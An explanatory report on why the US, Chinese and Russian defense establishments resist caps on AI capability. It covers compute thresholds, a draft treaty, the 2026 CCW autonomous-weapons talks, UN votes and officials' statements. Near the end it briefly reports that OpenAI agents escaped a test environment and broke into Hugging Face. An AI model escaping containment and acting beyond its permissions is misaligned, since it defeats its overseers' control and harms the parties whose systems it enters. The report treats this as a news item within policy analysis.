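# Why US, Chinese and Russian defense establishments reject caps on their AI capability

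## What a cap on military AI would limit, and whom

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan supply, fly drones and help commanders pick targets. The United States, China and Russia all fund such systems and want better ones. Since 2023 researchers, a few legislators and, in 2026, the heads of some leading AI companies have asked for limits on how capable AI may become. Most of these proposals address companies, but an effective limit would also constrain armed forces, because defense ministries train their own models and use the ones that companies train.

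The defense establishments of all three states, meaning their ministries, their armed forces and the officials who speak for them, resist caps on military AI. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines to binding rules. Russia has opposed even opening treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. China has seemed more willing to accept a treaty on some of these weapons, but it continues to build military AI.

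### Caps, use limits and supplier restrictions

A cap limits how capable an AI system anyone may build, or how much computation anyone may use to train it, whatever its intended use. Suppose a defense ministry wants to train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on decades of intercepted messages and field reports so that its analysts can query the whole archive. If the planned model exceeds the cap, the ministry cannot train it, even though the model would never be used in a weapon.

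A use limit restricts what people may do with an AI system but not how they develop it. For example, under a rule that a human must approve each strike, a defense ministry could train a model of any size and replace it with a larger one the next year. The rule would take effect only if someone connected the model's output to a missile battery, and an officer would then have to approve each strike. A cap doesn't restrict use, so a ministry could comply fully and still let a small, crude model well under the limit make firing decisions.

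Heads of government have found limits on use easier to discuss than caps on capability. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) took this from a television interview. According to the Chinese state agency's vaguer summary, Xi asked that AI remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The two positions are compatible, because a ministry that uses AI on its intelligence archive could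 keep a human in the chain of decision without giving up any capability.

Suppliers of the technology and their governments can also impose restrictions. If a defense ministry rents chips from a foreign cloud company, that company's government can cut off its access. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A company can also set conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought extra safeguards on military use and ended up in what The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* called a bitter contracting fight with the Pentagon.

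A supplier's restriction binds only that supplier's customers, and a defense ministry can escape it by finding another source. The lasting remedy is sovereign AI capability, meaning a state's ability to build, run and update advanced AI under its own control, without another state's or company's permission. Supplier restrictions therefore give a ministry a motive to build its own AI, but a cap would stop it from building above a certain level, and changing suppliers would not get around that limit.

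### Why proposals count computation

A large model learns by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers count them as floating-point operations, or FLOP, and write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros.

People who want caps would mostly prefer to limit what a model can do, but they count the computing operations used to train it because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, mainly argues that by the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, it may be too late to contain the system, whereas a regulator can set a limit on operations in advance. Operations are also a practical thing to limit because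 training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, most of them made by a short chain of companies, and outsiders have some hope of counting those chips.

A cap would prohibit developers from training models above a set amount of computation, whereas a threshold can trigger milder rules. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP and excludes systems built solely for military purposes. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP to define a "frontier model". Neither law stops a developer from training above its threshold.

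The number of training operations is a rough measure of capability. As researchers find more efficient methods, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 today, so a cap would loosen unless it was revised. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that some people would count only the main training run, while others would add later refinement and the computation spent running the finished model. Among the proposals it compares, Trager and others suggest 10^24 operations, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25.

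A cap can be based on measures other than the number of computing operations. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed industry-wide limits that would depend first on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the measures would include perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI addressed the proposal to other AI developers, and nothing in the reported version concerns a ministry that trains its own model.

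### A draft treaty with a training cap

The most detailed published proposal for a cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), written by private researchers at MIRI. It has fifteen articles with commentary and defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building it until it is safe. No state has adopted the text, and the researchers concede that the political will does not exist, but the articles show what a cap would mean for a defense ministry.

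Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, a ministry with a thousand such chips would reach the draft's limits as follows.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time to reach the limit on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any run up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval necessary | About 3 hours |
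| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | About 12 days |
| New model above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Past 12 days |
| Further training of an older model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Past 28 hours |

If the ministry planned to train its intelligence model with 10^25 operations, the draft would forbid the run, because that is ten times the ceiling. The model would be large but not exceptional, since about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). A thousand chips could complete the run in about four months. They would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, a small sum for any of the three ministries.

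The ministry has two ways to shrink its plan. It could train an existing model further on its own files, but it would hit the lower limit of 10^23 in little more than a day. Or it could train a new, smaller model in the monitored band. It would then have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the training data, including the intercepts and field reports, and get written approval from a US inspector and a Chinese inspector on the premises. A Russian ministry would also need both signatures if Russia joined. The draft's governing council starts with the United States and China as its only members.

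Defense programs get no exemption. Each state promises not to conduct runs above the ceiling and to stop companies from doing so. The technical body may authorize exceptions for activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A catch-all for "other activities deemed safe" might in theory admit a military model, but either Washington or Beijing could veto it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies and militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centers, and they offer lighter inspection at sensitive sites, where the prohibition would still apply.

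Other drafts would also cover military AI. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states prohibit the "civilian or military" development of AI above its highest threshold and meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold. The treaty that the 2025 review recommends would "ideally" cover military models too, according to a forum post, *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Crossing its threshold would trigger compulsory audits and, if the risks were unacceptable, a pause. If the danger lies in the model, it is no smaller when an army owns it, and exempting armies would leave unrestricted the programs that rivals fear most.

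The ministry could keep running models from before the agreement in monitored facilities, for intelligence work or anything else, because the ceiling applies to training. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender its larger chip clusters or permanently disable them, so a ministry that changed its mind would have less computing power than when it joined. Scher and colleagues do not expect states to start with this agreement. The first step in their staged path includes a limit on use, in which states jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes. The ceiling on training comes only after years of disclosure and testing.

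### The defense bodies and who speaks for them

In the United States, a cap on military AI would limit the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025. The State Department leads American delegations in arms-control talks, usually with Pentagon lawyers on the team. The Pentagon relies heavily on private companies for its most advanced AI. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, its chief digital intelligence officer, said that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for frontier models, the most capable general AI models currently available. MeriTalk also quoted him as wanting to "harness" the commercial lead of American laboratories for the department. A cap on American companies alone would therefore limit the Pentagon too, even if it did not mention the department.

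China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The defense ministry handles relations with foreign militaries and briefs the press, but it commands no troops. Foreign ministry diplomats negotiate on arms control in Geneva and New York. A conciliatory speech by one of them is weaker evidence of what the PLA wants than a similar speech by a general, although Xi heads both hierarchies.

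Russia's defense ministry runs the armed forces through the General Staff, under the president as commander-in-chief. In Russia too, the foreign ministry does most of the talking in international negotiations.

### No government has proposed a cap to them

By the end of November 2026 no government had publicly proposed a training cap to the US, Chinese or Russian defense establishments. The closest proposals came from legislators, who lacked the power to make such an offer, and no government had adopted one. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that on 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. Sanders also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described bills with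 the same aim in the United States and Britain.

Company leaders have supported some limits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline for US legislation on 30 November that includes mandatory testing and a possible waiting period before a powerful new model helps build its successor. But he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

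The White House said in September that a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But after the November elections, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* still described an AI treaty with China as something the United States might push for "if it ever does want to". The public record cannot rule out a private approach.

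The evidence on how these establishments regard caps comes from their responses to related proposals. They have answered calls for a pause in AI development and taken positions on the non-binding declarations of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. They have also taken positions on a proposed treaty on autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN agreement whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

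A ministry that refuses a binding rule on a single class of weapon would very probably refuse a ceiling on all its models, since the ceiling would restrict it more. But a state that accepts a ban on some autonomous weapons has not agreed to any limit on the size of the models it trains. Refusing a pause does not necessarily mean refusing a cap either. Stanley told his audience in September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", which is an objection to stopping alone and would not apply, at least on paper, to a cap that bound China equally.

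### Stated and inferred reasons

A reason is *stated* when an official or an official text gives it, and *inferred* when an analyst draws it from conduct, doctrine, budgets or interests. Suppose the ministry with the intelligence archive rejects a cap, and its stated reason is that rivals would cheat. If it has also just signed a ten-year contract for a new data center, an analyst may infer that it does not want to waste the money. Both reasons may be true. But the ministry may have stated the reason that sounds best abroad, and the analyst may have inferred a motive it does not have, because conduct nearly always fits more than one motive. An inference is stronger when several kinds of conduct support it and when other motives would have led the ministry to act differently.

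A directive binds the department that issues it, so it is good evidence of what the department has ordered or permitted. It often also shows the purpose its leaders were willing to state officially, but it is poor evidence of what they would accept in a treaty.

Officials give their reasons most openly in speeches, but each speech has an audience. Stanley spoke at a news outlet's event in Washington, hours before Xi's arrival and during a domestic dispute over regulation. His words are strong evidence of the Pentagon's public position but weaker evidence of how its officials weigh the matter in private. Trump's remarks carry more authority because he commands the armed forces, but he was speaking for the whole government, including its commercial interests, so his reasons may not be the generals' reasons.

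A UN vote records a state's position on a text on the day of the vote. It is hard to disown, but diplomats cast it rather than defense officials. Unless the delegation also explains its vote, as delegations often do, the motive is unclear, because a state may vote against a resolution over one paragraph, the choice of forum or who sponsored it.

Doctrine texts, such as the handbooks and journals in which officers set out how they expect to fight, are the best guide to what a military thinks it needs AI for, because officers write them largely for colleagues. They also include much argument among individuals, and a journal article by a PLA colonel is not a decision of the Central Military Commission.

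State-media commentary is the source furthest from the decision. Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group, covered the Shenzhen meeting partly through academics, one of whom said that the United States should remove the "negative factors" it had introduced into the relationship. Such an article is evidence of a position that Party editors are willing to print, but other evidence is needed to establish whether anyone in the PLA holds it for the same reasons.

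## What the three governments have refused and what they have accepted

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The meeting is a good test of what the United States, China and Russia will accept, because the decision needed the consent of all three.

The convention is a framework with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Campaigners and most governments want a sixth, on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants it to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict how states develop and use the rest. Such a protocol would mostly limit use, and development to some extent, so it would constrain the three governments much less than a cap would.

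### The proposals before the conference

A group of governmental experts has led the convention's work on these weapons since 2017. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the group's main question has been whether to create new regulation, either as a political agreement or a legally binding protocol. The experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in time for the five-yearly Review Conference. According to a United Nations transcript, a diplomat at a preparatory meeting described the result as "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". The experts had agreed on some possible contents but not on whether the rules would be binding.

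Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that a majority of countries supported the draft that week when the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, arguing that humanitarian law already governs the conduct of war. Russia, India and Turkey supported that view. Two diplomats said that Washington had also formally approached at least six countries to seek support for its position. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the Americans were trying to reach consensus.

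By November governments disagreed about the timetable and the legal force of any new rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. About a dozen states backed that deadline. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Review Conferences come every five years, so the American process would have run until about the next one, in 2031.

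Estimates of how many countries wanted a treaty vary. IBTimes UK cited a count of at least 50 countries, including France and Germany, that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time and named the United States, Russia and Israel as the major military powers that opposed the approach.

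### Russia blocks the agenda

The conference stalled on its first morning when Russia objected to letting observers take part, among them the European Union and civil society groups. Adopting the agenda required consensus, so the objection stopped the proceedings, The Straits Times reported in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Six hours later the conference's Swiss president still had no solution. The German news agency DPA described a narrower Russian demand, that observers speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK, which relayed the DPA report, added that no other state backed the demand and that a Russian representative had accused the European Union of "politically motivated statements".

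*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported the day before that diplomats expected the dispute. Løvold's newsletter is the most detailed public account of the week, but it comes from Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law, so his judgments need more caution than his record of the drafts.

Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to escape criticism over its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Experts disagree about whether anyone has yet used a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Those DPA consulted said there was no evidence of it, while activists say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts. The dispute over observers doesn't prove that Russia opposed negotiations, and its representative promised the conference "full, positive and constructive support".

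Because of the dispute, the parties could meet only informally and behind closed doors for much of the week. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said afterwards that procedural disagreements had also prevented them from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention, according to Anews.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced the wording of the mandate from draft to draft. Supporters of a treaty began with a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all of its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. They had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". A protocol to the CCW is a treaty, but an instrument can be anything from a treaty to a set of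 guidelines, so the second change would have removed the promise of binding rules. Delegates had also narrowed the purpose to mainly clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules added only "where necessary".

On Friday afternoon a compromise appeared on the screen. The parties would negotiate a "framework protocol" that codified the humanitarian law applicable to autonomous weapons, set out measures for implementing it and, "where appropriate", developed further rules. Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the convention is already a framework with protocols beneath it. AFP saw the same draft. Its report, reproduced in HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, says that the talks moved to a smaller room, where many delegates crowded around Russia's representative before midnight. Fifteen later left for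 hushed talks on a staircase.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Without instructions, the delegation could not commit its government. Some delegates suspected that it was stalling, though it may only have been waiting. Either way, Moscow had known for months what the conference would decide and could have sent instructions at any point in the week.

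The pro-treaty majority then made concessions in stages. The "framework protocol" became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then a similar instrument without the presumption. By about two on Saturday morning, the majority had given up any commitment to a binding result, and the draft on screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

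Under the final mandate, a group of governmental experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Anews reported that the group may also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly used the word, on a Russian proposal, to set up the committee that wrote the UN convention against cybercrime. But that committee's mandate was to elaborate a convention, whereas the experts in Geneva must elaborate something whose legal form they have yet to settle. Their mandate also does not require them to prohibit anything, so a text that merely restated existing humanitarian law would satisfy it.

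After more than ten years of discussion, the parties agreed to write an instrument on these weapons, but they did not agree to make it binding. Because decisions require consensus, any party can veto the instrument or a proposal to make it binding. The outcome fell short of the aim of António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who had set 2026 as the deadline for launching treaty negotiations. Nakamitsu still called it a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

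Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but the only last-night objections he attributes to a particular government are Russia's. The United States played its part mostly earlier, in the September deletions, the five-year plan and, by his account, the gradual weakening of the text before Thursday evening. An unnamed diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, insisted that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia.

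Both men could be right. When a single objection can block a text, a government that dislikes it can keep quiet while another objects. It is therefore unclear whether the United States would have accepted the word "negotiate" if Russia had. Washington wanted guidelines, so it would probably have insisted that the negotiations lead to something non-binding.

### What China accepted in Geneva

Press accounts of the conference counted China among the states willing to accept a protocol, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Reuters, as relayed by Khaama Press, listed the United States, Russia and Israel among the major military powers that opposed binding rules, but not China. IBTimes UK named the same three countries. If AFP's diplomat was right that a single delegation was holding out, China was not actively resisting a negotiation on the final night.

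A month earlier, however, China had abstained in a General Assembly vote on a call for negotiations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP (via The Straits Times) that Beijing had kept up a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". The record shows at most that China did not block a protocol and that reporters understood it to be ready to accept one.

The scope of the protocol also matters. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics: they are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once launched, kill indiscriminately, and keep learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop and that killed indiscriminately. A drone that found and attacked tanks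 by itself would lack at least one of the five characteristics if an operator could recall it.

If China still holds to that definition and requires all five characteristics, it could sign a protocol without giving up any weapon the PLA is likely to want. The ICRC's version would restrict China more, because it would ban any autonomous weapon designed to attack people, even if an operator could recall it. So we cannot tell from China's reported willingness to accept a protocol how much restriction it would accept.

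### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and its disarmament resolutions are not binding. States can therefore vote on principle with few consequences, and the votes show how many governments support an idea that the CCW cannot agree on. The Assembly's First Committee, which includes every member state, votes on disarmament texts each autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes on them in December.

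The committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The vote was 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2023, 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024, and 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025. The October 2026 vote was 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions, according to The Straits Times. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the 2026 resolution.

Russia voted against the resolution all four times. China never voted against it, and abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The United States supported it in 2023 and 2024, under Joe Biden, and opposed it in 2025 and 2026, under Donald Trump.

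The text of the resolutions changed over the same period, which may account for part of the American shift but is unlikely to account for all of it. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, whereas the 2026 resolution called for negotiations, so a government might have supported the first and opposed the second without changing its mind. But nearly all the states that supported the first also supported the second, and Le Poidevin's diplomats said the American position was still hardening in 2026.

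Since 2024 the Assembly has also dealt with military AI in general, from logistics software to targeting. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, sponsored a resolution on it that year. The committee approved the resolution by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The United States voted in favor, and Russia and North Korea voted against.

A follow-up in December 2025, Resolution 80/58, proposed a meeting on the subject. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the resulting "informal exchange" of states and nongovernmental organizations in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was the first such gathering under UN auspices, and the UN's disarmament office organized it to discuss risks and opportunities. Such a meeting places no limit on any participant, yet Russia had voted against the resolution that began the process.

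Governments divided more sharply over AI in nuclear command, the systems that leaders use to receive warning of an attack and send orders to nuclear forces. In November 2025 the UN First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of adding AI to those systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. A year earlier, the United States had endorsed human control in this field.

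### The REAIM declarations

At the REAIM summits, each government decides for itself whether to endorse the closing document, so states cannot block one another. A refusal is informative because the document is non-binding, and a government that endorsed it and later fell short would risk little more than some embarrassment.

The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a short "call to action" on the responsible military use of AI. About 60 states endorsed it, including the United States and China. The Dutch hosts had not invited Russia.

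The second summit met in Seoul in September 2024 and produced a longer "blueprint for action". Again, about 60 states endorsed the document, including the United States, but China did not. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), it contained a promise to keep nuclear weapons solely under human control.

The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew 1,200 participants, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. Officials from 85 countries considered a 20-point declaration that covered human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and personnel training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Thirty-five states endorsed it at the close of the summit and some others joined later, but neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

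In three years, the United States went from endorsing such documents to declining one. China had already stopped endorsing them at the second summit, and Russia has endorsed none of the three. None of the provisions Capacity lists from the declaration would have limited a model's size or ability. An army that already assesses risks, trains its operators and keeps a clear chain of command would have had very little to change. Heise online describes similar recommendations in the summit's final report, *Pathways to Action*, which advises armed forces to document how they reach decisions when they use automated weapons.

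### Two understandings between Washington and Beijing

After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House reported that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary echoed the statement. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which contained a similar principle. The Lima statement suggests that China probably did not object to human control of nuclear use as such. It does not show why China declined, because the blueprint covered far more than nuclear weapons.

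The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An air force could train a model to examine satellite images for signs of a missile launch, estimate where the missiles will land and recommend a response. A president who reads the recommendation and gives the order has kept control of the decision, even with five minutes to act and no other source of information. The United States or China could therefore add AI of any capability to its warning systems without violating the statement. The statement is also voluntary and includes no way to verify compliance.

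Trump and Xi's understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 appears broader, but the public evidence for it is weaker. The main evidence is Bessent's television remark that humans should always be involved in the military decisions that AI makes. Taken literally, the remark covers every military decision, from the choice of a supply route to the nuclear decisions covered by the Lima statement. But requiring human involvement is weaker than requiring human control. An officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in two minutes is involved in each strike, but few people would say that the officer controls them.

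In the Chinese readout, Xi asked for human control of AI, whereas Bessent described an agreement between the two leaders. A request by one leader does not commit the other. The readout also does not confirm the rule on military decisions as Bessent described it. In 2024, by contrast, the two governments published matching language.

Neither government has published a text of the Shenzhen understanding or any means of checking compliance with it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers conventional weapons, whether "involved" requires approval before an attack, or whether either defense ministry has received orders to apply it. Bessent runs the Treasury and has no authority over the Pentagon. His account is good evidence that the leaders discussed the subject and that the Trump administration wanted to announce agreement on it, but much weaker evidence that the two armed forces have accepted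 a rule.

Russia took part in neither understanding.

### The record in one table

The table lists the main instruments in order of date. "Use" means that the instrument concerns how armed forces employ AI or particular weapons.

| Instrument | Binding? | What it limits | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | No | Use | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
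| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, 2023 and 2024 | No | Nothing directly; promotes talks on weapons | For | Abstained in 2023; not against in 2024 | Against |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | No | Nothing directly; promotes discussion | For | Not against | Against |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | No | Use | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | No | Use, in nuclear decisions | Accepted | Accepted | Not a party |
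| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, 2025 and 2026 | No | Nothing directly; promotes treaty talks | Against | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | No | Use | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Proposed CCW protocol, 2026 | Yes | Use, and development of some weapons | Opposed | No reported objection | Opposed |
| CCW mandate to elaborate an instrument, 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
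| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026 | No published text | Use, in military decisions | Accepted, by Bessent's account | Xi asked for human control of AI | Not a party |

Russia has been the most consistent, opposing or staying outside everything in the table except the Geneva mandate, which it accepted after the other parties removed the words it disliked. The United States accepted non-binding documents through 2024, then began to refuse them in the General Assembly and at REAIM, though it still reached an understanding with China. China has abstained or declined to sign more often than it has voted no, and it has accepted general principles of human control in direct dealings with the United States.

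All three have accepted text only where it was non-binding or where its legal force remained open.

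## The fear of falling behind

American defense officials mostly defend their resistance to limits on AI by warning that the United States would fall behind China. They rarely spell out the reasoning, but it rests on four premises:

1. A lead in AI becomes a military advantage.
2. A cap would cost the United States its lead.
3. The United States could not win the lead back in time.
4. A cap would not hold rivals back equally.

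If all four are true, a department whose job is to win wars should refuse a cap. Officials have stated or implied each, usually in reply to people who wanted a pause.

### What American officials have said since 2023

In March 2023 the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and many academics signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, answered it that May at an intelligence conference in St. Louis. "No," he said. "Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community." Sherman thought a pause risked ceding leadership in AI to China or Russia (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). He served under Joe Biden, so the refusal came before the Trump administration's policy.

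On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system behaves as its makers and users intend. A poorly aligned system might complete a task by breaking its operators' rules.

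Most of the memorandum is about how the department should speed up. Hegseth launched seven projects, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting. Another develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from campaign planning to striking targets. A third aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". The rest cover simulation, deterrence, office work and GenAI.mil, which is meant to reach all three million of the department's personnel.

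Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not fixed by law, and he told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers, who must also permit "any lawful use". By August a Pentagon official was claiming that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini in four days, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

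Hegseth offered little support for his ranking of the risks, and gave no estimate of the American lead, how fast it might shrink, or how often misaligned systems fail. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that he assumed the race exists without arguing for it. Hegseth was also writing about how quickly the department should adopt models that companies had already built. The department could obey the 30-day rule under a cap by promptly installing each new model that stayed within it. But an official who ranks the risks as he does would probably reject a cap too.

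Calls to slow AI development became much louder in September 2026. In a post that drew more than 150 million views, Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's warning as part of a "doom loop". He said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the harm, according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal. Six days later he opposed regulating AI before its release. A reporter asked him about the July break-in at Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, by OpenAI agents that had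 escaped a test environment. Michael called the incident concerning but said he didn't know what regulation would have stopped it, BOL News reported. He suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some work while they studied the risks.

After Amodei's essay, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race that the United States could not lose, and said winning it was probably among the country's most important military and economic tasks. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava, which took these remarks from Politico, also quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who warned that an AI system could get out of control at the Pentagon as it could anywhere else. On 23 September, Cameron Stanley acknowledged that AI carried risks but rejected "unilateral disarmament". He expected the American industry to keep its lead, according to MeriTalk.

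### From better models to military advantage

At a Wall Street Journal conference in 2026, Michael said that China was six months to a year behind the United States in AI, and that the United States had more data centers and better semiconductors. But he also said that drone warfare in Ukraine had caught the Pentagon "flat-footed". The American stockpile had grown to about 500,000 drones, he said, while Ukraine expected to build eight to ten million in 2026. He described the military as quite conservative in its use of AI to fight wars, and said that it still relied mainly on intelligence reports, satellite images and human investigation to develop targets. His remarks, reported by Hindustan Times, suggest that the country with the best models had fallen behind in a kind of fighting largely invented by Ukraine, which trains no frontier models.

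Pentagon officials were also alarmed by the autonomous drones in a Chinese military parade and judged that they were lagging China, according to New York Times reporting summarized in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. If they are right, China can be behind in AI models but ahead in some of the weapons that use AI.

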